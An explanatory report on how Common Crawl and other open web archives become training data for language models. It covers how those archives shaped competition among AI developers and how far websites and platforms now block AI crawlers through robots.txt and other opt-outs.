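# Open web data, AI training and competition: what happens when archives and publishers restrict access

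## What are open data commons, and how do they become training data?

An open data commons is a large collection of text that anyone may download and, in practice, use. The best-known one belongs to Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has copied web pages in bulk since 2008 and gives the copies away. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take text from collections like this, clean it, and use it for pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Despite the name "commons", most of the text is neither owned by the public nor given away by its authors.

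### What counts as a commons

Text in the public domain has no copyright owner. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a work is in the public domain if its copyright has expired, if the law never protected it (as with US federal government documents), or if its owner has given up the rights.

Openly licensed text has an owner who has given everyone permission in advance. Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, under which people must be free to access, use, change and share the work for any purpose. The Creative Commons licence that requires only credit meets this definition, and so does Wikipedia's, which also requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. Licences that forbid commercial use do not. Dataset builders disagree about which licences to accept. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection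 for Dutch language models, treats Wikipedia's share-alike condition as conflicting with its own licensing rules.

Most text on the web is open to read but not openly licensed. A newspaper article that opens in any browser is normally under copyright from the day someone wrote it, and the newspaper has usually licensed nobody to copy it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that a search of 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons material yielded about 260 million pages, with 222 billion words, after quality filtering. By comparison, a single monthly release holds more than two billion pages. Creative Commons marks are also unreliable. *Common Corpus* (2025) notes that a logo on a blog may apply to one photograph and not to the writing around it. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by checking the thousand largest domains by hand and keeping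 only those where everything had an open licence.

Dataset licences also cause confusion. FineWeb, a collection of web text that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, has an open licence, but the licence covers only the compilation, so a newspaper still owns any of its articles in the collection. *The German Commons* (2025) excludes most web-crawled datasets for this reason. Developers who call a web dataset "open" usually mean that anyone can download it, which is what matters for competition between them.

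### How Common Crawl builds its archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google, which had bought his advertising company in 2003. He was worried about Google's "data moat." *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, quotes him calling it an "incredible advantage" for Google. He meant Common Crawl to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that otherwise only a large search company could gather. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, Elbaz still chairs the board, his family foundation provides most of the money, and the staff numbers about 18. AI companies began to contribute in 2023, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave $250,000 each. Amazon hosts the archive for free.

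The crawler, a program called CCBot, cannot fetch everything, so most of the work lies in deciding what to fetch. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, and ranks the domains in it by harmonic centrality. For a domain x, this score is the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other domain to x. A thousand sites that link straight to a newspaper add 1,000 to its score, and a thousand more that are two links away add 500. Baack describes what happens next. The score settles whether a domain gets in at all and how many of its pages CCBot may take. Pages that CCBot has never visited, or has not visited for some time, get extra points, and Common Crawl then moves the threshold until the list reaches the maximum size for one crawl. (Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*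 call the pages from each site a "randomly selected subset", which is hard to square with the ranking that its own engineer described to Baack.)

Common Crawl publishes the result about once a month. The October 2026 release has 2.16 billion pages and is 371.19 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is roughly a trillion bytes). *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a release of nearly the same size. CCBot gathered it in two weeks from 33.1 million registered domains, and about a third of the page addresses were new to the crawler. Most of the download is WARC files, which hold each page's raw code as the server sent it and total 85 tebibytes compressed. Smaller WAT files hold metadata such as links. WET files hold plain text and total under 6 tebibytes.

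A Common Crawl release leaves out much of the web. Common Crawl never copies a whole site, not even Wikipedia, and it usually skips images. Sites that few others link to are unlikely to be included. Its servers are in the United States, so it often receives the English version of a page that exists in several languages. Some large publishers, including *The New York Times*, block its crawler, CCBot. Long files are also truncated. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) found that, in a corpus of PDFs, the old limit of one mebibyte per file had truncated 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the text. Common Crawl raised the limit to five mebibytes in March 2025, which would still truncate 6% of the documents in that corpus, holding 30% of the text. These shares of text count everything in the affected files, including the part that is kept.

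CCBot's coverage also varies over time. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), a paper by Common Crawl staff, compares the domains in crawls from 2020 to 2025. The data fit a model in which about 40% of the eligible domains appear in every crawl, while the rest come and go. If all domains had the same odds of inclusion and the same odds of disappearing, the overlap between two crawls would instead shrink towards zero as the time between them grew. Within a site, CCBot returns less and less often to pages that never change (Common Crawl, 2026). An article may therefore be missing from the October release but present in one from two years earlier, so anyone who wants broad coverage has to combine many releases.

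People sometimes confuse Common Crawl with the Internet Archive, another American nonprofit, which runs the Wayback Machine. The Wayback Machine lets a reader enter an address, pick a date and see the page more or less as it looked that day. Common Crawl's captures are poorly suited to this because they are mostly bare code spread over a hundred thousand files. They are meant for running a program over a billion pages rather than looking up a particular one.

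### From a news article to a model

When CCBot fetches a local newspaper's report that the council has closed a bridge, the resulting WARC file contains the story along with the site's menu, a cookie notice, advertising code and a list of other headlines. The raw page is bad training material. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents how the FineWeb team cleaned such pages, which makes FineWeb a good example of a step that many developers keep secret.

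Penedo and colleagues started with 96 Common Crawl releases and had to extract the main text from each page. The ready-made WET text kept too many menus, so they ran their own extraction software on the WARC files. To check that this was worth the expense, they trained small models (1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) that differed only in the version of the text used for training. The models trained on the custom extraction scored better on eight standard tests. The team tested later choices in the same way and trained more than 70 models in all.

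They then applied rough filters to remove addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages with too much repetition or other signs of junk. The bridge report would pass. About 36 trillion tokens remained. A token is the unit developers use to count training text, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

Suppose a news agency picked up the report and forty newspapers ran it with small edits. Penedo and colleagues looked for such near-copies using MinHash, which turns the five-word sequences in each document into 112 short fingerprints, divided into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance is about 5% when they share half,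 77% when they share three quarters and over 99.9% when they share nine tenths. The method keeps one randomly chosen copy from each cluster of duplicates, so the surviving version may well come from a newspaper that did not write the story.

FineWeb's developers got better models by removing duplicates within each of the 96 releases separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, than by removing them across all releases at once. They had expected removal across all releases to give the best data, but it cut the collection to 4 trillion tokens and barely helped. In the oldest release they examined, the text it kept was worse than the text it removed. Because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each release, an article that CCBot captured in three different months can appear three times.

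A last round of filters removed pages with too few lines ending in punctuation, too many repeated lines or too many very short ones, leaving 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues also made a smaller set, FineWeb-Edu, by having a language model grade a sample of pages for educational value and training a classifier to imitate the grades. The classifier kept 1.3 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did markedly better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the larger set.

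In pretraining, software breaks the article into tokens and feeds them to the model in order. After "the council has closed the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that "bridge" becomes a little more likely. The program repeats this across trillions of tokens, usually going through each text once or a few times. The trained model runs without access to the article, so deleting it from FineWeb after training does not change the model.

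### What robots.txt can and cannot do

The newspaper's usual way to stay out of all this is robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may fetch. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, mainly with search engines in mind, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, turned it into a formal internet standard. The site owner puts the file at a fixed address, names a crawler and lists the paths that are off limits. To keep CCBot away from an entire site, Common Crawl's *CCBot* page gives two lines:

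```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler that follows the robots.txt standard looks for rules under its own name and, if there are none, for rules under an asterisk, which apply to all other crawlers. If two rules conflict, it follows the one with the longer matching path. If the file is missing, the crawler may fetch anything, but if the server returns an error, it must assume that it may fetch nothing. Crawlers should not normally use a saved copy of the file for more than a day, so a new block can take effect quickly.

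These rules work only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow them. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Common Crawl says that CCBot obeys them, but it also warns that other crawlers falsely call themselves CCBot. Even when operators are honest, a site that blocks CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot by name does not block a crawler that launches next month. Using the asterisk would block the new crawler, but it would also shut out most search engines. The standard covers only fetching, so a newspaper cannot use it to let a crawler index an article while forbidding anyone to train on it. Each file also applies to only one website, so if another site reposts the bridge report, that site's robots.txt applies to the copy.

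Some website owners have stopped asking crawlers to stay away and now use technical barriers to block suspected ones. Common Crawl has noted the popularity of these "robot defenses", which sometimes block archive crawlers too.

### Limits on collecting, keeping and using

A robots.txt block limits the collection of pages by stopping future crawler visits. Publishers who want more can try to limit storage, by having archives delete the copies they already hold, or use, by making it unlawful or costly to train on a copy from any source. The bridge report shows that these limits affect very different things.

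Suppose the newspaper publishes the report in September 2026, CCBot captures it that month, and the newspaper adds the two lines above on 1 December. CCBot then stops crawling the site, but the September release stays available, and a startup founded in 2027 can download it with the report included. Common Crawl's *Overview* says that the corpus is hosted on several academic cloud platforms as well as on Amazon, and that users may download all or part of it. An unknown number of companies and universities have done so. Some of them will have filtered the September text into datasets of their own, and some may have trained models on it. The block doesn't affect any of these copies, but it keeps the newspaper's reporting from December onwards out of Common Crawl for existing and new users alike.

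To have the September copy removed, the newspaper has to ask Common Crawl to delete it. Common Crawl publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it has received, but it describes its WARC files as "immutable once written", and publishers dispute how much it has removed. If Common Crawl deletes every copy it controls, the 2027 startup can no longer get the report there. A company that downloaded the release in October 2026 still has the report and can train on it again next year.

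Only a limit on use would bind both companies. If a court or legislature decided that training on the report required permission, the rule would apply no matter when each company obtained its copy. The newspaper would still have to find out whether they had used the report, which is often hard. Even Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama 3 models, did not release the text it trained them on.

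## How did free web text shape competition between AI developers?

Elbaz hoped that free web data would help newcomers compete with Google, and for language models it partly did. Free text spared newcomers the cost of crawling, and many of them went on to make good models. But the richest companies used the same text and combined it with computers and private data that were not freely available.

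### GPT-3's training mix

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the model from which it later developed ChatGPT. OpenAI had no search engine, and it took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, OpenAI downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019. It kept pages that resembled text it already trusted and removed near-copies, which left 570 gigabytes. It then added Wikipedia, two collections of books called Books1 and Books2, and WebText2, which holds pages that Reddit users had linked to.

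| Dataset | Tokens stored | Share of stored tokens | Sampling weight | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

People often quote the 60% as Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's data. It is a sampling weight, meaning the share of the text fed to the model during training that came from Common Crawl. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in all. Sixty per cent of that is 180 billion, so the model saw 180/410, or 0.44, of the Common Crawl text and never met the rest. Wikipedia's 3% comes to 9 billion tokens, about three times what the collection held, so the model went through Wikipedia roughly three times. The researchers thought Wikipedia better than the average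 web page and accepted some repetition to get more of it. (The WebText2 row doesn't quite add up: 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes.)

In 2020, a rival to OpenAI could have downloaded Common Crawl and Wikipedia, which together supplied 63% of GPT-3's training mix, and imitated WebText2 by following links from Reddit. The books, which made up 16% of the mix, would have been harder to reproduce. OpenAI did not release Books1 or Books2, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The rival would also have needed something like the cluster of specialised chips that Microsoft provided to OpenAI.

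### From The Pile to FineWeb

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, set out to give everyone a dataset fit for training a model like GPT-3. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, 825 gibibytes of English text (a gibibyte is about a billion bytes) from 22 sources. Filtered Common Crawl pages had the largest weight, at 18%. Biomedical papers had 14%, a book collection called Books3 had 12%, and the rest included court opinions, computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The group trained models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on The Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The model trained on The Pile did better on every part of The Pile, as expected, and it also improved on separate tests.

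Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reports that it contained around 200,000 books from pirate sources, most of them published in the last 20 years and so still under copyright. Large companies used it anyway, including Meta for its first LLaMA model and the financial data company Bloomberg for BloombergGPT. Microsoft and Nvidia gave Books3 a weight of 14.3% in their training data (*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, 2022), more than EleutherAI had given it.

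Microsoft and Nvidia trained on much the same free text as EleutherAI but had more hardware. Their model had 530 billion parameters, while the largest that EleutherAI trained on The Pile, using a cloud company's computers, had 20 billion. The Pile later went offline after criticism of Books3 (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026), but anyone who had already downloaded it still had a copy. Its successor is the openly licensed Common Pile of Kandpal and colleagues.

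In 2021 and 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, built BLOOM, an open alternative to the companies' models. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and was trained on a French public supercomputer under a grant worth about three million euros. The researchers picked many of their sources by hand, in dozens of languages, yet 38% of their 1.6-terabyte corpus was a filtered version of Common Crawl. Baack reports that they thought leaving it out would depart too far from earlier practice. Free text and free computing allowed a group with no product to sell to build a model of GPT-3's size two years after OpenAI.

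Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, are the best evidence that a developer could compete using public text. Meta used only data that anyone could obtain. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that 67% of the training text was Common Crawl text that Meta had filtered and another 15% was C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl published by Google, so 82% came from one nonprofit's archive. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters, after training on more than three times as much text. Meta was not a startup, however, and training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 high-end chips.

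Meta published the recipe for LLaMA's training data but not the data itself. The AI startup Together followed the recipe and released the result as RedPajama. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built RefinedWeb, a dataset of about five trillion tokens, entirely from Common Crawl. It trained its Falcon models mainly on RefinedWeb and released part of the dataset. *Dolma* (2024) describes another open corpus of three trillion tokens. FineWeb followed with 15 trillion, about thirty times as many as OpenAI had stored for GPT-3. *Common Corpus* describes a dataset of about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text.

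Developers' demand for text also grew. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the amount of training text per active parameter in models whose parameters anyone can download has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A newcomer now needs far more text than OpenAI did in 2020, so it saves more by not having to collect that text itself.

### How much depended on Common Crawl?

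In a 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack argued that generative AI in its current form "would probably not be possible without Common Crawl". Of the 47 text-generating models he examined, released between 2019 and October 2023, at least 30 (64%) had trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. The true share may well be higher, because some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Llama 2, published nothing about their data. Baack also pointed out that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens. That figure is its share of the stored tokens, while its share of the tokens used in training was 60%.

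Baack's count shows that Common Crawl was commonly used to train language models, but not what their developers would have done without it. Google had been crawling the web for two decades, and OpenAI now runs its own crawler, so companies like these would probably have gathered the text themselves, later and at some expense. It is much harder to imagine EleutherAI or a university laboratory doing so. Common Crawl may therefore have affected who could make chatbots more than whether chatbots would exist. Baack's figures do not test this, because they don't separate developers who could have paid for a crawl from those who couldn't.

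Baack also found that most developers used filtered versions of Common Crawl that others had published, rather than filtering it themselves. One of the two most popular versions was Google's C4, so some of the help newcomers got came from Google, whose advantage Elbaz had wanted to reduce.

### Who has caught up since 2023

At the end of 2023 no other developer had publicly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. A year later, the programmer Simon Willison counted 70 models from 18 organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one (*Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, 2024). Google was the first other developer to reach that level, in February 2024. The list also includes Anthropic, Amazon, the French startup Mistral, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent,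 and OpenAI itself. Prices also fell. OpenAI had charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4, and at the end of 2024 it charged $2.50 for the better GPT-4o. Willison attributes the fall to competition and greater efficiency.

The count of eighteen overstates how many organisations could build such a model from raw text. Princeton University is on the list because its researchers further trained a model that Google had released, and the startup Nexusflow did the same with models from Meta and Alibaba. A developer who starts from someone else's downloadable model doesn't need a web archive. Chatbot Arena votes also measure which answers people like, which is only loosely related to how well a model handles hard problems.

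Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have since become the main challenge to the leaders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, considers Meta's Llama 2, from mid-2023, the first to approach the frontier. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including some unexpected ones. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Yet Gul also describes the frontier itself as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

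Estimates of how far the challengers lag range from three to ten months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three in October 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, using a list of tests that it fixed in advance and that included some outsiders had never seen. In one of the unseen tests, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was level with American models about two months old.

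*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, also found that open models trailed closed ones, by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public test questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so the private results deserve more weight.

The gap between Chinese and American models varied during 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking in July and cost 40% less. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, and in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months.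 A lag of six months or somewhat more seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026.

It is unclear how much of this catching up was due to free text, because the companies that did it have mostly not said what they trained on. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report described fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that collected the models' answers in bulk. Training on another model's answers is called distillation. The committees were arguing for action against Chinese AI and may overstate the importance of distillation, but free web pages clearly weren't the only thing the challengers used. The two explanations are compatible, because distillation usually improves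 a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and a company still has to get that text somewhere.

### What free text did not equalise

Computing power is the most obvious thing that a web archive can't supply. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels that figure speculative. This is about eleven times its estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, less than six months after GPT-5's release. It also scored far above GPT-4, with under a third of GPT-4's estimated computing. Developers with fewer chips have evidently been able to follow because training methods keep improving, but being the first to reach a given level of performance appears to take much more hardware.

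Developers also differ in how they filter web text, so two companies that download the same Common Crawl release won't end up with the same training data. Penedo and colleagues published the recipe behind FineWeb, which gave every newcomer a decent starting point. But a developer with more chips can run many more filtering experiments than Penedo's team did and keep the results private.

User data favours companies that already have customers. A chatbot provider can see which answers people accept, which they reject and where they give up, and can use this to train the next version. A company that releases a model for others to download usually sees much less of how people use it. Interconnects' forecast *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies continuous training on live feedback as a possible way for closed developers to pull ahead. If this happens, their advantage would grow,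 since better models attract more users, who provide more feedback.

Developers also pay for text that doesn't exist on the web. To turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, OpenAI had workers write ideal answers and rank the model's replies. Companies now hire doctors, lawyers and programmers for similar work. Synthetic data, which is text generated by a model for training, is cheaper per word, but its quality depends on the model that generates it, so the owners of the best models have an advantage. Open-weight models reduce this advantage somewhat, because anyone can run one to generate text.

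### Private book collections

Developers with enough money can buy text that the commons lacks, such as books. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic describes how the company built its library. It first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, including Books3. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and started buying print books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on this and kept the files for its own use. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. Other companies can buy the same second-hand books, so Anthropic has no monopoly, but a group like EleutherAI could hardly have afforded to buy and scan them on this scale.

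It is less clear whether OpenAI has trained on books that sit behind a paywall. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) investigated this in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, using 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. They split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and gave the model being tested a multiple-choice question on each, asking it to pick the original wording over three paraphrases by another model. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders.

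A model might pick correctly because it was trained on the book, or because it is good at telling human prose from machine prose. The researchers therefore compared books published before the model's training cutoff with later books, which should not have been in its training data. They report an AUROC score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen earlier book gets a higher recognition score than a randomly chosen later one, so 0.5 means no sign of recognition. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54 and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 0.56.

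The GPT-4o score is based on only 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96, which covers everything from faint to nearly perfect recognition. Two of the supposedly unseen books also turned out to be contaminated. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.64, on the free preview chapters of the same books, but the difference was not significant when the researchers used more closely matched passages. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, founded the publisher, and the paper argues for a market in training licences.

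The study is fair evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some paywalled book text, but poor evidence of how the text got into its training data. Rosenblat and colleagues found all of the tested books in LibGen, a pirate library, so OpenAI would not have needed to get past the paywall. A small developer willing to break the law could also have used LibGen, so it is a less exclusive source than a warehouse of scanned books.

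### What developers disclose

OpenAI published GPT-3's data mix in 2020 but nothing comparable for GPT-4. Leading developers have since tended to list the kinds of data they train on. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists publicly available internet text, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web text, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated. Neither card gives token counts or sampling weights. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not to release the data or state how often they sampled each source. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) observes that only a few projects release everything, including data, code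 and training logs.

Outsiders have found some indirect evidence about OpenAI's training data. The company publishes its tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on what the sample contains. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate that the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39% non-English and 7.4% books, and that the sample for GPT-3.5's was 62.6% code. But a developer can train a model on a different mix of text from the one used to build its tokenizer, so these figures do not show how much of GPT-4o's training text came from Common Crawl.

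## How much of the web is now closed to AI crawlers?

Only a few per cent of websites refuse AI crawlers, but most large news publishers do. Published estimates range from under 1% to about 75%, depending on which sites a researcher looks at and whether each site counts equally or in proportion to the amount of text it has. Most estimates also leave out blocking that isn't recorded in a public file.

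### The 2024 audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known measurement, audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the open training datasets C4, RefinedWeb or Dolma. As summarised in *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), hardly any of these domains restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt in April 2023, but a year later such restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the three datasets and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

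Longpre and colleagues also compared the 2,000 domains with the most tokens to a random sample of the other domains in these datasets. They found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the largest domains and 3.4% of the random sample, according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026). Checking websites at random therefore makes the web look open, but a developer who wants the largest sources will find about one in four restricted. Older text from these domains stayed available in C4.

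Sites also objected in their terms of service. These restricted 45% of C4, according to Chowdhury's summary, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Lawenda checked terms of service in October 2026 and found objections on fewer than 0.1% of sites. Longpre's 45% figure gives more weight to domains with more text, but this can hardly explain such a wide gap. The two studies probably counted different kinds of terms, since Lawenda looked only for refusals of AI training or of text and data mining.

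### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt named an AI crawler and barred it from the whole site, or if the site published some other refusal of AI training. By this measure, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the most visited websites, were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out.

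Startups are at the other extreme. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of software and finance companies backed by the American startup investor Y Combinator, and could determine the crawler rules on 569 sites. Eighteen blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and three blocked a crawler that AI search services use to find pages. Even in this group, slightly more sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot (13) than OpenAI's GPTBot (11). The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but their counts are simple enough to check.

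News publishers have more to protect. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) followed 30 of the largest English-language news sites and found that about three quarters had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Lawenda also cites two wider surveys, one by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), who measured blocks on GPTBot across a million popular sites, and one by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), who compared reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation.

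| Sites | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites on the Common Crawl list | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% | Lawenda |
| Czech sites on the Common Crawl list | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% | Lawenda |
| Y Combinator startups | Block on at least one training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Random domains from training datasets, 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% | Longpre and colleagues |
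| Top million sites | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 2,000 largest domains in training datasets, 2024 | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | Block on at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| 30 large news publishers | Block on an OpenAI crawler at some point | about 75% | Zhao and Berman |

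Only 9.1% of misinformation sites with a robots.txt file blocked an AI crawler. The text still open to crawlers is therefore a skewed sample of the web, which matters for the quality of models trained on it.

None of the 2026 counts weights sites by how much text they supply, so they can't be used to update the 2024 figure of 5% of tokens. That share would probably be higher today, given how many large sites now opt out. But a threefold rise in the number of websites with a block need not mean a threefold loss of text, because a Czech shop selling bicycle parts counts as much as a national newspaper in Lawenda's figures.

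### Platforms that opt out for their users

The owner of a small site may not know that it opts out of AI crawling, because many small sites run on a platform that writes robots.txt for them. To identify who wrote each opt-out, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with the platforms' templates.

A single template from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, accounted for 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 70% in Slovakia. It contains the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, which means that search engines may use the pages but that they may not be used for AI training. Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, introduced this format in 2025. Lawenda checked older copies of 25 shops in Common Crawl and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, evidently in one update. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in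 November, the opt-out was already selected.

Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to the German level. Shoptet's default had more than quadrupled the number of Czech opt-outs within weeks, assuming that none of the shop owners would have opted out on their own. Few owners do when they have to change the setting themselves. On Squarespace, a website builder whose setting to block AI crawlers is off by default, 0.19% of sites use it. On the Polish shop platform IdoSell, which blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, 95% of shops have the block.

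Platform defaults account for a smaller share of opt-outs elsewhere, at 15% to 20% in Poland, Hungary and Germany. It is an open question in the EU whether such a default legally counts as the text owner's decision. A developer that obeys robots.txt cannot collect the text either way, but defaults make the supply of text less predictable because a platform can close or reopen thousands of sites at once. In a small language, those sites may be a noticeable part of the web.

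### Sites missing from Common Crawl's lists

Lawenda's lists of domains have a flaw that affects many studies of this kind. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it seldom get into Common Crawl. Counting opt-outs in a list of sites taken from Common Crawl therefore misses many of the sites that object most clearly.

Researchers can measure the error for Slovakia because its registry publishes a list of all 493,505 registered .sk domains. Lawenda drew 10,000 at random, and 7,787 responded.

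| Slovak sites in the random sample | Responded | Opted out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Common Crawl list | 2,010 | 59 | 2.94% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 276 | 4.78% |
| All | 7,787 | 335 | 4.30% |

The rate is 4.30% for the whole sample but 2.94% when calculated from the Common Crawl list. Using the list therefore understates the rate by 1.36 percentage points, or nearly a third.

Blocks on CCBot explain the difference. Of the sites not on the list, 2.75% block CCBot by name, compared with 0.35% of those on it. The listed sites may have added the block after CCBot's last visit. Among the remaining sites, the opt-out rates are 2.03% off the list and 2.59% on it, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 97% of the unlisted sites do not block CCBot by name, so Common Crawl lacks most of them for other reasons, such as having too few links pointing to them.

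The list also exaggerates the role of platform defaults. They account for 71% of the Slovak opt-outs on the list but only 30% in the random sample, because Common Crawl has good coverage of Shoptet's shops and poor coverage of sites that chose to block it. But the list underrepresents sites that use Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, which blocks CCBot and which customers have to switch on. Of the 47 sites in the random sample that used this file, 46 were missing from the list. Lawenda used the Common Crawl lists to find that at most 2.1% of Cloudflare's sites use the file, so that figure is probably much too low.

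*Consent in Crisis* is less affected by this problem because Longpre and colleagues started from datasets whose text mostly predates the blocks, then checked what restrictions the same domains had since added.

### Blocks that the network enforces

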